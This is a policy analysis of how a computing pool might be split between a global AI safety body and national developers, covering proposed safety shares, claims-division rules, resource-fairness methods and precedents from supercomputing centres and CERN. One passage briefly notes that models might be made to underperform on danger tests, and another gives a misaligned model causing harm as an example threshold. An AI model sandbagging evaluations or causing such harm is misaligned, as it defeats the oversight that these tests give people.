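None of the three designs specifies how much compute the safety side would get. Published proposals range from about 5% to a third, but they are for companies and national funders, so they apply to a global safety body only by analogy.

### The published figures

The highest figure, and one of the oldest, comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; final version in *Science*, May 2024). In it, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They cited estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety, and argued that training bigger models wouldn't solve the problem and that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. None of this explains why the share should be a third. The closest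 they come to justifying it is a remark that the sum would be comparable to spending on AI capabilities, which suggests equal spending on the two, with the rest of the budget going to other research.

OpenAI had pledged 20% a few months earlier, in July 2023, for the narrower purpose of aligning superintelligence. That pledge doesn't show how many chips the safety team received.

Since then, the industry doesn't seem to have moved towards a third. Gan cites Anthropic's estimate, based on best-effort labels, that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. Finke, in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, found that safety work made up a falling share of Anthropic's published research, but warned that the count weights every publication equally. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that commits them to monitoring and outside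 audits but, as Gan notes, reserves no compute for safety research.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* included an option in which the US government would require each frontier company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. The group spent less than a week on its proposals and calls them tentative.

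| Source of the figure | Safety share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | At least one third | AI research budgets, with ethical use included |
| OpenAI's 2023 pledge | 20% | Compute secured by July 2023, spread over four years |
| AI Futures Project, pilot | 5–20% | All of a company's compute |
| AI Futures Project, later floor | 25% | All of a company's compute |
| Anthropic, one week in 2026 | About 6% | Research compute only |

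These percentages are hard to compare because they are shares of different things. Under the 70/25/5 split, safety would get 25 of every 30 chips that do research, or 83%. If the same company gave safety a third of its research compute, safety would get 10% of all its chips.

### When the last chip does equal good

Economists usually approach a question like this by comparing how much good one more unit of a resource would do in each use. If one more accelerator would do more good in safety work than in development, it should move to safety. Accelerators should keep moving until one more would do equal good on either side.

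A simple formula makes this concrete. Let *s* be the safety share of the pool, and let

value = *a* ln(*s*) + *b* ln(1 − *s*),

where *a* and *b* are the weights that somebody puts on safety work and on development. The logarithms (ln) build in diminishing returns. Doubling the safety body's machines adds the same value whether it starts with 1,000 or 10,000, so each extra machine adds less than the one before.

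A little more safety compute adds value at the rate *a*/*s* and reduces the developer's value at the rate *b*/(1 − *s*). These rates are equal at the best split, so *a*(1 − *s*) = *bs*, which gives *s* = *a*/(*a* + *b*). If the weights *a* and *b* are in the ratio 1 to 2, safety work gets one third of the compute, and if the ratio is 1 to 4, it gets one fifth.

Neither Bengio and colleagues nor OpenAI appear to have used this formula. But anyone who accepts it and defends a one-third share for safety is claiming that 1% more compute for the developer is worth twice as much as 1% more for the safety body. Defending a fifth implies that it is worth four times as much. Choosing a share therefore requires a judgement about these relative values, which data on chips can't settle.

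The requests in the invented example also imply weights. A safety body that asks for 40,000 of the 100,000 accelerators implies a weight of 2 for safety work to 3 for development. The developer's request for 90,000 would leave 10,000 for safety work, which implies 1 to 9. By this measure, they disagree about the relative importance of safety work by a factor of six.

A moderate mistake in the share loses fairly little value. If the right weights are 1 to 2, the best share is a third, and choosing a fifth instead loses as much value as shrinking the whole pool by about 5%. Choosing 5% is as bad as losing about a third of the pool. So if the formula is roughly right, choosing between a fifth and a third matters much less than deciding whether to stay near today's level. A 5% share would be right only if the weights were 1 to 19.

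### Where the formula breaks down

The formula treats development as a good thing that safety work displaces, but the AI Futures Project doesn't see development as good, at least near full automation of AI research. It wants a large share of compute to go to customers partly because this takes compute away from development, so its 25% and 5% don't imply weights of 5 to 1.

Some safety work also makes models more capable. For its projections, the AI Futures Project assumed that spending 25% of a company's compute on safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% on them directly, so a fifth of the safety compute effectively goes to development. If capability gains are welcome, this spillover is a reason to give safety more. With weights of 1 to 2 and a one-fifth spillover, the best safety share rises from 33% to about 42%, because the developer loses the equivalent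 of only 0.8 of an accelerator for each one it gives up. If the aim is to slow development, though, the spillover doubles the developer's effective research share from 5% to 10%.

Gan's model also suggests that regulators need to know about such leaks before fixing a share. Gan chose a single constant split to do reasonably well across 13 assumptions about how safety research works. Under the ten assumptions without leaks, this split came within 0.15 percentage points of the lowest catastrophe probability that a constant split could achieve if the regulator knew which assumption was true. Under the other three, the gap reached 5.9 points. These numbers rest on assumed risks, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, so the comparison is more useful than the numbers themselves.

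Other safety work depends more on access to models than on compute. Bengio and colleagues wanted outside auditors to have on-site access from the start of development, including access to a model's internals and permission to train it further. Without such access, a safety body with 40,000 accelerators might use them on weaker public models, and its results would be less useful. An allocator who applied the formula mechanically would then cut the body's share, even if that allocator had caused the problem by refusing access.

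Returns may also be flat at first. Suppose the safety body has 10,000 accelerators and wants to train a comparison model, which would take 15,000 accelerators six months. If the results would be useless if they came after six months, accelerators 10,001 to 14,999 add nothing, and under the last-unit test each of them would go to the developer. The allocator has to compare the whole block of 5,000 with what the developer would do with it. Often the extra accelerators are needed only because of a deadline, since 10,000 could finish the same work in nine months.

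Giving safety work a larger share isn't automatically safer, and could be harmful if the work fails. In Gan's model, part of the risk builds up with each month that people use an AI system of a given capability. In the extreme case where researchers learn nothing from safety work, moving compute to it from capability research prolongs each stage and raises the total risk.

Finally, the formula treats serving customers and capability research as a single category, "development". Gan separates them and finds that the better source of extra safety compute depends partly on how much of a developer's compute already goes to research. In his baseline, developers should take some from capability research once it uses more than 64% of their compute, even if customers could use everything that research eventually frees. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the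 first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so it only suggests that the extra safety compute should come from research.

### What counts as safety research?

Bengio and colleagues defined safety work broadly. Their list includes making models honest, making them behave predictably in new situations, understanding their inner workings, reducing bias, testing for dangerous abilities and defending society against misuse. Companies would do some of this anyway, because customers want reliable products.

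A developer can meet a fixed percentage largely by relabelling work it already does. Suppose a developer with 60,000 accelerators must use 25% of them, or 15,000, for safety. It already uses 12,000 to develop a model that follows instructions more reliably. If it counts that work as safety research, it can comply by moving only 3,000 more, or 5% of its total. The relabelling need not be dishonest, since better instruction-following does prevent some accidents.

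Companies know more about their own projects than any regulator does, so the AI Futures Project would have auditors check that companies publish their work, rather than judge whether each project counts as safety research. Companies would publish the results of everything they ran on the safety compute, along with all the code except approved omissions. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

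This seems cleverer than asking an inspector to judge each project, but the group acknowledges that companies won't want to use their best production code in experiments they have to publish. The research may therefore concern systems unlike the ones that matter. The group would start with a floor of about 5%, low enough to tolerate even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. It would adjust the publication rules until they worked, then raise the floor to perhaps 25%. The alternative it takes most seriously is to keep the work private and have auditors estimate how much the company would gain from using any capability insights.

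Companies could also meet the floor by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits, and presumably to a global safety body. They would then find it harder to relabel other work as safety work, because they would no longer choose the projects. They could still donate their oldest and slowest chips, unless the rule counted computation rather than chips.

### When chips can do research

AI systems increasingly do research themselves, so compute partly replaces the researchers a safety body can't hire. A body with 100 staff, for example, can now use spare chips to run AI agents that propose and test ideas.

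According to the think tank Institute for Progress, Anthropic gave its models an open problem in AI safety and compared them with two human researchers who had a similar time budget of five to seven days. The models improved performance by 97% and the humans by 23%. The gap is striking, but it comes from one problem, two people and a company testing its own product. Similar time budgets also don't mean similar costs, since many copies of a model can work at once. The problem had a measurable score, whereas much of safety research is messier, and Institute for Progress notes elsewhere that progress on work with checkable answers may not carry over to messier tasks.

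Automation doesn't necessarily raise the best share for safety work. If AI agents doubled the results from every chip on both sides, the split in the formula would stay the same. The split changes if results become more responsive to compute on one side than on the other.

Suppose safety research relies mostly on people, so that 1% more compute raises its results by only 0.3%, compared with 0.6% in development. If the underlying weights are 1 for safety and 2 for development, multiplying them by these figures gives weights on compute of 0.3 and 1.2, and the best safety share of compute is one fifth. If automated researchers then raise the safety figure to 0.6%, the share rises to one third. Someone could therefore consistently favor giving safety a third of the budget but a fifth of the compute, as long as the safety body spends a larger share of its money on people than developers do.

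Developers will automate too. The Institute for Progress reports that Anthropic's models already outperform people at speeding up AI training when both have the same amount of time, so responsiveness may rise on both sides.

People also disagree about whether chips and researchers can replace each other beyond some point. Automated researchers use compute both to think and to run experiments. If experiments are the bottleneck, extra agents produce more ideas than can be tested, and a shortage of chips becomes more serious as research labour gets cheaper. The Institute for Progress cites such bottlenecks as one reason full automation might only maintain the current rate of AI progress. It also cites Epoch AI's finding, as of August 2026, that independent benchmarks showed no recent speedup.

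Estimates of how much compute speeds up AI progress differ. Gan assumes that ten times the research compute makes capability research about three times as fast, with the research model held constant. The AI Futures Project estimates that the same increase would make an intelligence explosion (a rapid run of AI systems improving AI) about five times as fast. An allocator would most want to know how well chips can replace safety researchers, which neither number measures.

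Another of the AI Futures Project's options would favour safety work when companies automate AI research. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier, ideally with an exception for safety work. The exception would give safety researchers better AI assistants than the developer's capability teams have. However, it would also bring back the labelling problem, and the group would drop the exception if companies abused it.

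### Waiting for a danger threshold

The Institute for Progress proposes specifying which kinds of automated AI research would pose severe risks, setting thresholds for them, and encouraging companies to move compute and talent only after someone crosses a threshold. A fixed share, by contrast, applies whether or not anything has gone wrong. Under the proposal, these resources would go either to wider use of existing AI or to safety, which includes making society more resilient to threats such as cyberattacks.

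Its examples of thresholds include:

- models that improve faster than some set rate
- an AI system that finds an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption
- an AI system that someone uses to design and make an effective biological weapon for less than a set cost
- a misaligned model, or several, causing more than a set amount of harm.

The Institute for Progress offers these as illustrations, not proposed thresholds. It asks the American testing centre to develop guidelines on the right division between capability research and safety techniques, but doesn't propose a safety share itself. The guidelines would also cover how to move researchers and machines while keeping companies commercially viable. The institute doesn't claim that the present situation justifies a reallocation.

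One advantage of waiting is that nobody gives up useful computing for a danger that never arrives. Fist, Khan and colleagues, who worked on the proposal, write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that they aren't sure slowing AI research would do more good than harm even if the danger does arrive, because governments might regulate badly. Safety researchers may also learn more from later models, which resemble the dangerous ones more closely and can do more of the research.

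In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh describes a more aggressive version of waiting called "burn the lead". The US would build a lead of at least a year over its rivals, develop the most capable AI it could still control, and then spend the lead on automated alignment research. Marsh thinks an international agreement would be much safer. A country that sees a rival building such a lead may escalate before the rival starts the safety research.

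The first argument against waiting is that people may not notice the threshold in time. Bengio and colleagues supported requirements that take effect automatically at capability milestones, but noted that current tests can reveal a dangerous ability without reliably ruling one out. Developers would also have a reason to make their models underperform on the tests, though the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect that. It seems more worried about the politics, because by the time everyone agrees that AI has passed the milestone, AI may have passed more dangerous ones, or the government may have changed its mind.

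Gan gives a different reason to start early. In his model, safety knowledge reduces every later risk, and customers lose less when compute is taken from them early, because there is less compute to take and the models are weaker. A constant safety share of 14.8% cuts the assumed chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 58%. A share that starts at 25.8% and later falls to 5% cuts it to about 52%, with the same total loss to customers.

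That pattern is almost the reverse of the AI Futures Project's plan to start at 5% and increase. Gan assumes that regulators can already tell safety work from other research and that early lessons remain valid for stronger models. The AI Futures Project is less sure that safety work can be told apart, and it expects smarter AI to make later safety work more valuable. When Gan assumes that only part of the knowledge carries over to stronger models, a constant rule with a similar safety share lowers the risk only from about 87% to 77%. He also accepts that the case for front-loading weakens if safety research becomes more productive fast enough.

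Some members of the AI Futures Project would slow frontier development aggressively today and others see little or no benefit in doing so yet, but all of them want to try moderate measures now. The evidence seems to favour a modest share now and a larger one after a trigger. Trying a 5–20% safety floor would show how companies evade the rules before much depends on them, and the formula suggests that the first increases above 5% are the most valuable unless safety deserves very little weight.

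Compute can also be added at short notice more easily than researchers can. Suppose the safety body has 10,000 accelerators in normal times and gets another 23,000 when a danger threshold is crossed. It could have the extra machines within days if the developer can interrupt its training run. It could not recruit researchers who know how to use them that quickly, so it would need to hire them in advance unless automated research had advanced enough to do their work.

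Stockpiling compute for an emergency is risky, because a developer could use it if the arrangement collapsed. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* makes this objection to the ten-year delay in *AI 2040*, during which compute keeps growing. By 2033 the stock would be about 100 times larger, which the AI Futures Project itself estimates would make a later intelligence explosion roughly 25 times as fast. Forethought leans towards limiting hardware growth at first, though it isn't sure. For a common pool, that would favour taking the safety body's extra chips from those the developer already has, rather than buying more.

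## What formulas could divide a limited pool?

A fixed safety share ignores what either organisation needs in a given year. Alternatively, both can submit requests, with an agreed formula dividing the pool when the requests exceed it. In the invented example, the safety body asks for 40,000 accelerators and the national developer for 90,000, but the pool has 100,000. Economists call this a *claims problem*, or a bankruptcy problem, because the usual case is an estate too small to pay everyone with a claim on it.

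*Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems* (Thomson, 2014) traces the formal study of such problems to O'Neill's work in 1982. A rule must hand out the whole pool and give each claimant at least zero and at most what they claimed. The theory was not developed for AI, so applying it to accelerators is reasoning by analogy.

### Four rules for 100,000 accelerators

*Proportional division* gives everyone the same fraction of their claim. The pool covers 100/130, or about 77%, of the total claimed, so the safety body gets 30,769 accelerators and the developer gets 69,231.

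*Equal awards* gives everyone the same amount, except that nobody gets more than they claimed. An equal split would be 50,000 each. The safety body claimed only 40,000, so the developer gets the other 60,000.

*Equal losses* cuts every request by the same amount, but never below zero. The requests exceed the pool by 30,000, so each side loses 15,000, which leaves 25,000 for the safety body and 75,000 for the developer. The safety body loses 37.5% of its request and the developer only 17%.

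The *contested-garment rule*, from a dispute in the Talmud over a garment, divides equally only the part that both sides claim. The safety body asks for 40,000, so it concedes the other 60,000 to the developer. The developer concedes 10,000 to the safety body. Both claim the remaining 30,000, so each gets half of it, and the totals are again 25,000 and 75,000. Aumann and Maschler (1985) extended this principle to any number of claimants in *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud*.

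The contested-garment rule and equal losses can divide a smaller pool differently. The contested-garment rule moves from equal losses towards equal awards when the pool is less than half of total claims, according to *The exclusion dilation operator for bilateral claims problems* (2026). If a supply problem cut the pool to 60,000, the safety body would get 20,000 under the contested-garment rule and 5,000 under equal losses.

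With the full pool, the choice of rule shifts up to 15,000 accelerators. At the rental prices used earlier, these would cost roughly $200 million to $400 million a year, at least twice the British institute's budget.

### What exaggeration does

These calculations assume that both requests are honest. Suppose the developer still needs 90,000 accelerators but claims 160,000. The table shows what the safety body would get, with and without a cap on each claim equal to the size of the pool.

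| Rule | Both claims honest | Developer claims 160,000 | Same claim, capped at 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 30,769 | 20,000 | 28,571 |
| Equal awards | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Equal losses | 25,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Contested garment | 25,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

Without a cap on claims, the equal-losses rule can leave a small claimant with nothing. The developer would get the entire pool without having to explain how it would use 160,000 accelerators. The contested-garment rule effectively caps claims, because no claimant can contest more than the whole pool.

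A cap reduces what the developer gains by exaggerating, but it still gains 5,000 accelerators under equal losses and about 2,200 under proportional division. The safety body then has a reason to exaggerate too. Under the contested-garment rule, if the developer claims the full 100,000, the safety body would have to claim 80,000 to get the 40,000 it needs.

If both sides claim the maximum, every rule in the table gives them 50,000 each. Ashlagi, Karagözoğlu and Klaus (2012) proved a general version of this in *A non-cooperative support for equal division in estate division problems*. When claimants choose their own claims, a wide class of rules leads to equal division in every equilibrium (where nobody gains by changing only their own claim). So a long negotiation over the rule could be pointless if nobody checks the claims.

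The equal awards rule rewards exaggeration only if a claimant can benefit from spare machines. In the slides for *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues note that users of a shared computer gain nothing under this kind of rule by asking for more than they need. Likewise, a safety body that can use only 40,000 accelerators gains nothing by claiming more. But if it could rent out the spare ones, it would gain by claiming 50,000, because it would receive them all.

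In *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents*, Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne (2026) study whether making claims costly would keep claimants honest when they always want more. Proving a true claim has a cost, perhaps in staff time, and a false claim costs at least as much per unit because of investigations and fines. Under the contested-garment rule, a claimant receives half an accelerator for each extra one claimed. Claimants therefore gain nothing by exaggerating if each falsely claimed accelerator costs them at least half an accelerator's worth. Honest claims remain worthwhile as long as proving them costs no more than half an accelerator's worth for each accelerator claimed.

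When there are two claimants, no other rule keeps them honest over such a wide range of costs. Under proportional division, the gain from claiming one more unit can range from almost nothing to almost a full unit, depending on the other claims. So if proving a true claim costs anything, claimants will sometimes ask for less than they are due. With the requests in the example, the developer would gain about 0.24 accelerators for each extra one it claimed, and the safety body about 0.53. An allocator who could predict the requests might still find costs that worked, but would normally have to set them before seeing the requests.

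Checking claims uses up resources even when everyone is honest. If proving a claim used up a tenth of the amount requested, proving the two honest requests would use up the equivalent of 13,000 accelerators. That is more than the developer could gain by exaggerating under a cap, so light checks with occasional heavy fines may be better than full documentation every year. But fines only work if someone can sometimes tell an inflated request from a real need.

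A developer can also gain without inflating its total claim, by splitting into three subsidiaries that claim 30,000 accelerators each. Equal awards then gives 25,000 to each of the four claimants, so the developer's combined award rises from 60,000 to 75,000 and the safety body loses 15,000. Under equal losses, splitting would reduce the developer's award from 75,000 to 67,500. Under proportional division, it would make no difference. Zumer and colleagues report that O'Neill showed the proportional rule is the only one, given a few basic conditions, under which splitting has no effect.

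The same thing could happen without trickery if three countries each brought a developer that really needed 30,000 accelerators. Equal awards would again leave the safety body with 25,000. So equal awards protects a safety body well against one large developer but rather badly against several smaller ones.

### Dividing chips and researchers together

A claims rule divides one resource at a time, so it could give the safety body 40,000 accelerators but too few people to use them. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposed a way to divide several resources at once in computing clusters, where some jobs need mostly processors and others mostly memory.

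An organisation's *dominant resource* is the resource for which it needs the largest fraction of the total supply. Dominant resource fairness gives each organisation the same share of its own dominant resource and makes that share as large as possible.

Suppose the pool has 1,000 researchers and 100,000 accelerators. A safety team needs 20 accelerators per researcher, and a development team needs 200. Each safety researcher uses 0.1% of the researchers and 0.02% of the accelerators, so researchers are the safety body's dominant resource. Each development researcher uses 0.1% of the researchers and 0.2% of the accelerators, so accelerators are the developer's dominant resource.

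Let *x* be the dominant share that both receive. The limits are:

researchers: *x* + 0.5*x* ≤ 1

accelerators: 0.2*x* + *x* ≤ 1

Researchers run out first, at *x* = 2/3. The safety body gets about 667 researchers and 13,333 accelerators, and the developer gets about 333 researchers and 66,667 accelerators. The other 20,000 accelerators stay unused because no researchers are left to use them.

Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, list four properties that Ghodsi and colleagues proved for this method:

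- Each side does at least as well as it would with half of everything. With 500 researchers and 50,000 accelerators each, the safety body could employ all 500 researchers but the developer could equip only 250. Both get a third more under dominant resource fairness.
- Neither side would prefer the other's allocation. With the developer's bundle, the safety body would have only 333 researchers. With the safety body's bundle, the developer could equip only 67.
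- Nobody can do better without making somebody else worse off.
- Neither side gains by lying about its needs. If the safety body said that it needed 100 accelerators per researcher, it would get 50,000 accelerators but only 500 researchers.

All of this depends on each team using accelerators and researchers in fixed proportions. A safety team with 20 accelerators per researcher would have no use for a 21st, and a development team with only 199 per researcher would have to leave someone idle. That assumption is reasonable for many computing jobs, but not for a laboratory where AI agents can do some of the research.

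If the developer can replace researchers with agents, it may gain by lying. Suppose it says it needs 400 accelerators per researcher. It then gets 80,000 accelerators and 200 researchers, which is 13,333 more accelerators and 133 fewer researchers than before. A developer with good agents might welcome that exchange. The safety body would also gain in this case, with 800 researchers and 16,000 accelerators, but many of those researchers might have preferred to work for the developer, and they are free to refuse.

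Another problem is that some work can't be done in part. The comparison model from the previous section needed 15,000 accelerators for six months. With 13,333, the safety body would miss its deadline even though 20,000 accelerators were idle. A sensible allocator would lend it the difference, but the formula doesn't provide for loans. Parkes and colleagues showed that when tasks can't be divided, no method can keep all four properties, even if the requirement that neither side prefer the other's bundle is weakened. They designed a method that gives up the guarantee against lying. The theory for resources that can't themselves be divided is newer still. *Envy-Free Allocation of Indivisible Goods under Leontief Preferences* (2026) says it begins the systematic study of that problem.

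A safety body may also have a finite job, such as testing one model before its release. In *Fair and Efficient Allocations with Limited Demands*, Narayana and Kash (2021) found that dominant resource fairness is often inefficient here, because another allocation could help one party without hurting anyone. Their alternative removes the inefficiency and still leaves each party at least as well off as an equal split would. A party may prefer another party's share, though this was rare in their simulations.

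Under this method, the safety body can lose researchers when the pool grows. If the number of accelerators doubles to 200,000 and the number of researchers stays the same, the safety body's allocation falls from 667 researchers to 500. With accelerators more plentiful, the developer needs as large a share of the researchers as of the accelerators, so the two sides split the researchers equally. Ghodsi and colleagues point out in their slides that no method can rule out this kind of loss while also being efficient and giving each user a fair minimum. Since the supply of chips can grow much faster than the supply of trained people, a safety body that accepted this formula might also want a guaranteed minimum number of researchers.

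### Auctions and credits

Prices could help divide the pool, and whoever ran the auction wouldn't need to know how each side planned to use its machines. Sandholm's *Dynamic Proportional Share Scheduling in Hadoop* describes a system for a shared computing cluster in which users bid for capacity. Each user's share depends on how fast they are willing to spend compared with everyone else, so a user who accounts for a tenth of the spending gets about a tenth of the machines.

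Bidding with real money favors the richer bidder. If OpenAI bid its $50 billion compute budget for 2026 and the British institute bid its entire $88 million, the institute would get about 176 of the 100,000 accelerators. A developer can sell what it makes with them, whereas most of the benefit of safety testing goes to people who aren't bidding. The bids would therefore be a poor measure of the work's social value.

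An allocator can avoid this by setting the budgets first, in credits that only buy time on the shared machines. If the safety body receives 30% of the credits and both sides spend at a steady rate, it gets 30,000 accelerators. Credits are more flexible than a fixed share. Before an important release, the safety body could spend three months' credits in one month and get about 56,000 accelerators, as long as the developer didn't raise its bids. It would then have nothing to spend for two months. The developer might bid more in the same month to delay the tests, though this would use up credits it needed for training.

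The two sides could also trade one resource for another. Economists have studied a version in which everyone starts with an equal share of each resource and trades at market prices. In the example, each side would start with 500 researchers and 50,000 accelerators. At the market price of 700 accelerators per researcher, the developer would trade the time of about 56 researchers for about 38,900 accelerators.

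| Method | Safety body | Developer | Left unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, no trading | 500 researchers, 10,000 accelerators | 250 researchers, 50,000 accelerators | 250 researchers, 40,000 accelerators |
| Dominant resource fairness | 667 researchers, 13,333 accelerators | 333 researchers, 66,667 accelerators | 20,000 accelerators |
| Equal split with trading | 556 researchers, 11,111 accelerators | 444 researchers, 88,889 accelerators | Nothing |

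Trading puts everything to use, but the developer gains much more than the safety body. The safety body has far more accelerators than it can use, so they sell at a low price. With only two traders, though, the price would depend on bargaining, and the safety body might get a better one by holding out.

Trading also rewards lying. If the safety body claimed to need 40 accelerators per researcher instead of 20, its spare accelerators would look scarcer, their price would rise, and it would end up with 625 researchers instead of 556. The same lie would gain it no researchers under dominant resource fairness.

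Whether either side should be allowed to sell credits for cash is a separate decision. A safety body short of money for salaries might sell its credits to the developer. After a few years of this, it could have a decent budget but very little computing time. Credits that only the original recipient can spend would prevent that, but would waste machine time whenever the safety body had little to run, unless it could lend the time to someone else.

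### What the formulas leave open

Somebody has to decide whose claims count before anyone can apply a formula. The developer's 90,000 accelerators might include machines for its customers. Universities, or a country with no developer, might also want a share. Each new claimant changes the result for the others, and under equal awards the number of claimants can matter more than the size of their claims.

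The formulas also don't settle whether the two bodies deserve equal standing. Equal claims are commonly required to receive equal awards, which *Historical claims problems* (2025) describes as basic impartiality. Equal awards seem less fair if a safety body asks for 50,000 accelerators to test a dangerous model and a developer asks for 50,000 to build a slightly better chatbot. Weights can reflect such differences, but choosing them takes the same judgement as choosing a fixed share. Under dominant resource fairness, for example, if the developer had twice the weight of the safety body, it would get about 91,000 accelerators and the safety body about 9,000.

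Someone must then certify how much each side needs. One option is to measure what each side uses, as Ghodsi and colleagues suggest, but their slides also show how users cheated such systems. One search company gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy enough, so users ran pointless loops to keep their usage figures up. Past use would also be a poor guide to the needs of a new safety body, which might have used very little because it had no machines.

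A certifier could therefore have a lot of influence even under a formula that looks automatic. If the certifier decides that the safety body needs only 30,000 accelerators instead of 40,000, the safety body loses 5,000 under the contested-garment rule, about 5,800 under proportional division and the full 10,000 under equal awards. Equal awards protects the safety body best when the developer exaggerates its needs, but it also takes the most from the safety body when the certifier reduces its claim.

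## How do shared scientific facilities divide machine time and costs?

Shared scientific facilities have handled competing claims to their resources for decades. They mostly set broad percentages for different purposes and let people decide how to allocate each share. American supercomputers, European supercomputers, the physics laboratory CERN and the satellite organisation Intelsat each do this differently, and all four are only analogies for dividing resources between a global AI safety body and national developers.

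### Panels, officials and directors

The US Department of Energy's two most powerful open machines are Frontier, in Tennessee, and Aurora, near Chicago. Congress pays for them through the department's budget, and scientists who publish their results use them free of charge. Frontier has 9,856 nodes with four accelerator chips each, or 39,424 chips in all. The safety body in the invented example is asking for about as many chips as Frontier has, though Frontier's are several years old.

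Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar (2026), in *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar*, give the current division of time on these machines:

- Up to 60% goes to INCITE, a programme open to researchers from any country, whoever funds them.
- 30% goes to the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), for work that serves the department's mission.
- 10% is a reserve for the directors of the two centres.

NERSC is a US Department of Energy computing centre. According to its *Allocations Overview and Eligibility*, 80% of its machine time goes to research that department officials select, 10% to the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), and 10% to the director.

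The department sets these percentages as policy and can change them. INCITE's 60% is a ceiling, and DOE Office of Science's *Call for Proposals* puts ALCC's share between 10% and 30%. A DOE Office of Science plan archived in 2008 would have given INCITE at least 80% of the hours on the office's leading machines, so the open share is now at least a quarter smaller than planned.

A percentage share also depends on which hours are counted. INCITE awarded 37 million node-hours on Frontier for 2026, which was 60% of the hours available for allocation but 43% of the hours there would be if every node ran all year. Maintenance and faults presumably account for much of the difference. A treaty that promised a safety body 30% of a computing pool would need to specify whether that meant 30% of the chips or 30% of the hours left after such losses.

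INCITE comes closest to having independent experts decide. For 2026, 109 reviewers judged 142 proposals. According to INCITE (2024), a primary reviewer and two secondary reviewers read each proposal, and a panel then meets to rate and rank the proposals in its field. Reviewers stay out of discussions where they have a conflict of interest. They rate each proposal from "excellent" to "poor" on its method, its team, the importance of the research and whether the requested time is reasonable. Staff at the centres separately check whether the software can use the machine efficiently.

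A committee of centre directors and senior managers makes the final choice, mainly from the panels' rankings, and may cut a project's hours to fit more projects in. The department must approve the results. Reviewers found about 125 of the 2026 proposals (88%) worth supporting, but only 75 received time.

A new safety body might do badly under this system. INCITE (2026) asks reviewers whether all the applicant's staff are already in place, and the answer would be no for a body that had money but was still recruiting. The question is sensible because unused hours are lost, but it favours established teams. Of the 20 projects seeking to renew a multi-year award, 19 succeeded, compared with 46% of new proposals.

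INCITE reserves 10% of its time for researchers within ten years of their doctorate. Their proposals go through the same review panels as everyone else's, but the managers then consider them separately. In 2026 these researchers received 16% of the time, so the minimum probably made little difference that year. Only 13 of 37 applicants succeeded. A similar reserve for safety research would keep the quality check without making every safety project compete directly with developers' projects.

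Officials have more say in ALCC. Outside experts review the proposals, but an internal group of department managers selects the winners. Applicants must also name a sponsor in the relevant part of the department, and according to the DOE Office of Science's *ALCC FAQ*, projects without the sponsor's input will not be competitive. A team with excellent reviews could therefore lose if no official supports its project.

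Unsuccessful INCITE applicants can appeal over procedural and clerical errors, but not over scientific merit. Appeals go to the programme manager or the centre directors, who sit on the committee that made the decision. An applicant who wins an appeal receives time only as it becomes available, so a safety body could get its time after the developer had released the model.

Even a generous award of machine time might not cover some of a safety body's most important tests. Berrill and colleagues explain that users are not allowed to keep information about developing nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on these machines. Testing whether a model could help someone make such a weapon may well produce that kind of information.

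### Time in return for money

EuroHPC, a partnership between the European Union, individual countries and private members, buys supercomputers for Europe. The Union receives access time in proportion to what it pays towards a machine, and the host country or group of countries keeps the rest. EuroHPC allocates the Union's share to users, and the hosts allocate their own.

This gives each payer something close to an entitlement. It would suit a safety body with rich sponsors, but not one with today's budgets, which are only enough to rent a few thousand chips. Member governments could instead pay for a larger share and assign the time to the safety body, though they might attach conditions.

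In January 2026, *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* extended EuroHPC's role to "AI gigafactories", which would train and run very large models. Each would need at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the strongest existing "AI factory", one of EuroHPC's smaller AI centres. When the Union adds money for gigafactories from other programmes, EuroHPC's other members must at least match it. Countries commit their money before the call for candidates opens, and EuroHPC's governing board chooses which projects to fund.

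The amendment also creates a legal basis for the Union to own part of the computing time and pass it to start-ups, according to Open Future's *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation* (2026). Start-ups may also get time that countries lend to EuroHPC, but this is less secure. The regulation's recitals, which explain its aims, encourage countries to lend a "reasonable share" of uncommitted time on AI factories and gigafactories. Lending is voluntary and doesn't count towards a country's contribution, so a country with busy machines has little reason to do it. A safety body that relied on these loans would probably get the least time when developers were busiest.

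No single EuroHPC member can veto a change to the rules. All delegations supported the 2026 amendment, but the Council of the European Union (2026) needed only a qualified majority, so a future amendment could pass despite some countries' objections. EU courts can review EuroHPC's decisions, so a disappointed party can take its case outside the organisation. Court cases are slow, though, and a few months' delay could matter a great deal for a pre-release test of an AI model.

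### Equal votes and advance pledges

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, separates payment from voting power. Its member states pay assessed contributions based on national income, and Germany, the largest contributor, pays about a fifth. Each member has one vote on the CERN Council regardless of how much it pays. The Council adopts the budget by a two-thirds majority of the members voting, so no member can block it alone. If the Council can't settle a dispute between members about CERN's founding convention, the members can take it to the International Court of Justice.

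Most of the computing for CERN's main accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, comes from outside this budget. A grid of more than 150 computing centres around the world stores and analyses the data. Each year the physicists running the experiments estimate how much processing and storage they will need. An independent group of experts, the Computing Resources Scrutiny Group, examines the estimates and recommends changes. National funders then pledge capacity for the following year, usually for a particular experiment. The machines stay in their own centres.

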